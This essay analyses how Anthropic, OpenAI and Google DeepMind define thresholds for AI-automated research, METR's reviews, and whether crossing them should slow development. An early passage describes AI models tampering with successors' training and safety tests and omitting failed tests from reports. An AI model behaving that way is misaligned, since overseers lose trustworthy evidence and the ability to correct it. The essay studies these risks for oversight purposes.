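The main fear is that people will no longer be able to check a successor before they depend on it. Faster progress alone could cause this. Suppose a company finishes a much better model every 26 weeks and needs six weeks to test each one. If progress becomes five times as fast, a new model will arrive about every five weeks, before the company has finished testing the last one.

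AI would also do much of the checking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that AI systems widely used at an AI company could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. A model that writes its successor's training data and runs the safety tests could pass on a harmful tendency and omit the failed tests from its report. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers past the threshold account for the possibility that AI has tampered with much of their key evidence.

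A check before public release would come too late for this danger, because a model does AI research inside the company first. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, according to the *System Card* (2026) it published six weeks later.

### Replacing researchers or speeding up progress

A company can define its threshold by the jobs AI could take over or by how much faster AI progress becomes. Anthropic uses both measures. Its models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is automating the research.

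OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

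Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also used both kinds of definition in its September 2025 version, which the company updated in April 2026.

| | Job AI can do | Speed of progress | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its researchers and engineers | Twice as fast | Stronger security, full logging of AI development, externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | Act as an engineer for every researcher | – | Safeguards before deployment |
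| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Five times as fast | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Replace any Google team that improves AI | Substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

A company can meet one kind of test without meeting the other. If it automated every research job but ran short of chips, it would meet the job test even though progress hardly sped up. A company whose researchers all worked much faster with AI could meet the speed test while people still made every important decision.

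A job test can give an earlier warning, but it is hypothetical, because a company is unlikely to withdraw its researchers for six months to see whether models can do the work without them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from a model that is superhuman at a few narrow tasks. The objection is fair, since models can already direct experiments more efficiently than experts can on TasteVal but still fail at open-ended research.

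A speed test relies on results that come late, because a developer needs several models to establish a new trend. If the pace of progress has doubled and the company takes a year to be sure of it, its models will have improved in that year as much as they would have in two years at the old pace.

The speed tests also set different thresholds. A company working at three times its old pace would be well past Anthropic's threshold but still well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic's doubling is harder to reach than it sounds, because it applies to overall progress, not researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve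 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

### How Anthropic changed its definition

Anthropic has rewritten the speed test twice since February 2026. The first version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the test refers to progress in AI capabilities, compared with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

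Version 3.4, from July, added a second comparison. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. These invented figures, in points gained per year on some index of capability, show the effect:

| Fastest earlier pace | Expected pace without AI | Actual pace | April wording | July wording |
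|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | Crossed | Crossed |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 10 | 14 | 20 | Not crossed | Not crossed |

In the middle row, research has become harder and AI has made up for it, so progress continues at its old speed. Anthropic wanted to exclude this case. It argues that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect runaway progress.

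That is reasonable if the worry is speed, but less convincing if the worry is that people can no longer check the work, because AI is responsible for half of all progress in the middle row. A model has the same opportunities to tamper with its successor whether the company is speeding up or keeping its earlier pace. The job test doesn't cover this case either, since it requires AI to be able to replace the entire research staff.

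Anthropic also made the threshold slightly harder to meet. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead to" greater acceleration, but since July that acceleration has had to seem likely. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, frequent changes are awkward when the same company writes the definition, applies it and faces the consequences of crossing the threshold.

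### Staff surveys in place of tests

Anthropic used to rule out that a model had reached the threshold by showing that it failed certain research tasks. By November 2025 that no longer worked. In a post reproduced in *wunan's shortform*, Hjalmar Wijk noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research. Staff who used the model heavily reported a median uplift of 2 times.

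In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of the tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion. Besides doubting the survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a group of only 16. METR also faulted the argument for overlooking substantial acceleration of research before full automation, which a survey about whether a model can replace a researcher would miss.

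METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons included its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The second reason is sensible, but METR could use it only because the model had already been out for some time. A company deciding whether to start using a new model doesn't have that evidence yet.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with "less confidence than for any prior model". The speed test is also hard to apply because the company has to work out why models are improving, as well as how fast, and much of the evidence for the cause is confidential.

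Randomised experiments could replace some of the guesswork. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup.

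Because everyone does the same task, participants can't inflate the result with extra work of little value, as they can in a survey. But the pilot compares two models with each other rather than with unaided work, and its task, making code faster, is among the things models do best. It also measures how fast people work, which is only an indirect measure of how fast AI progresses. New tests may not stay useful for long either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

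### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR assessed whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model (METR, 2026). The second question matters because a speedup that began earlier would not show up as an effect of the new model.

METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic complied with its own threshold. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

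OpenAI had more control over METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. In return, METR got fairly deep access. It could read the model's unedited reasoning and test a version described as "railfree". Even so, the model had more outside scrutiny for self-improvement than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluator, while biological risks and cyberattacks had at least two each.

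METR's longer assessment of Anthropic, from August to October, was much more extensive. Bot Mutiny reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

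These precautions are good, but they can't replace the missing evidence. Anthropic redacted METR's key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that would best show whether acceleration will continue. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the question, though, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

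### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because models should cross an early warning threshold before the risk becomes high.

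Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that, on a reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz also cites rising estimates of the speedup, from at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model and then 1.9 from METR. The last increase came from including unreleased Anthropic models, which outsiders could not have tested.

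On the July wording, METR's 1.9 falls just short of the required doubling, though the margin of error includes 2. The comparison with a world without AI's help is harder to pass. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, other factors would have raised the pace to about 1.18 times its old level anyway, so the actual pace is

1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6

times what Anthropic could have expected without AI. On the same assumption, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to pass, which is close to the top of METR's range.

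This calculation doesn't prove Cotra wrong. The earlier period already included some help from AI, so the true pace without it may be lower than the baseline suggests. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, not only one it has observed, and METR saw internal forecasts that it can't publish. But METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models, and Anthropic's models have come close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks behind it. METR's word, "plausible", fits the evidence better than a firm yes or no.

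The job test is a long way from being met. METR found that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of work that Claude leads and projected near-full automation by the end of 2027. But those figures cover only six months, so they are a poor guide to when the last and probably hardest tasks will be automated.

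### Whether crossing it should slow anyone down

Anthropic doesn't have to stop developing models when one crosses the threshold. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Its current policy firmly commits it to delay in only two situations. Either it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

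Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a delay might matter most. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is the main argument against a unilateral pause, and it is strong if competitors are only months behind and would not follow the example. But it also favours whatever a leading company already wants to do, and every company can make the same argument about its competitors.

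OpenAI's written rule for the Critical level is stricter. The framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and the April 2025 version calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, the framework never defines the safeguards. OpenAI could therefore end a halt by writing a standard it already meets.

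A coordinated slowdown would avoid the problem of pausing alone. In June, Anthropic proposed that companies and governments create a way to slow down together and verify that everyone is doing so. It said it would take part if its competitors verifiably did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have also publicly supported pacing development. Mowshowitz expects that self-improvement on the current schedule would probably kill everyone, and he wants Congress to obtain METR's full report.

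The hard part of a pause in AI development is verifying it. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, but a company that has agreed to stop training larger models could keep improving its software with the chips it has. To detect that, inspectors would need to see how the company divides its computing power and how quickly its algorithms are improving. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment and redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress. A verifiable pause would require Anthropic and its competitors to give inspectors much of the information that Anthropic now withholds for fear of speeding those competitors up.
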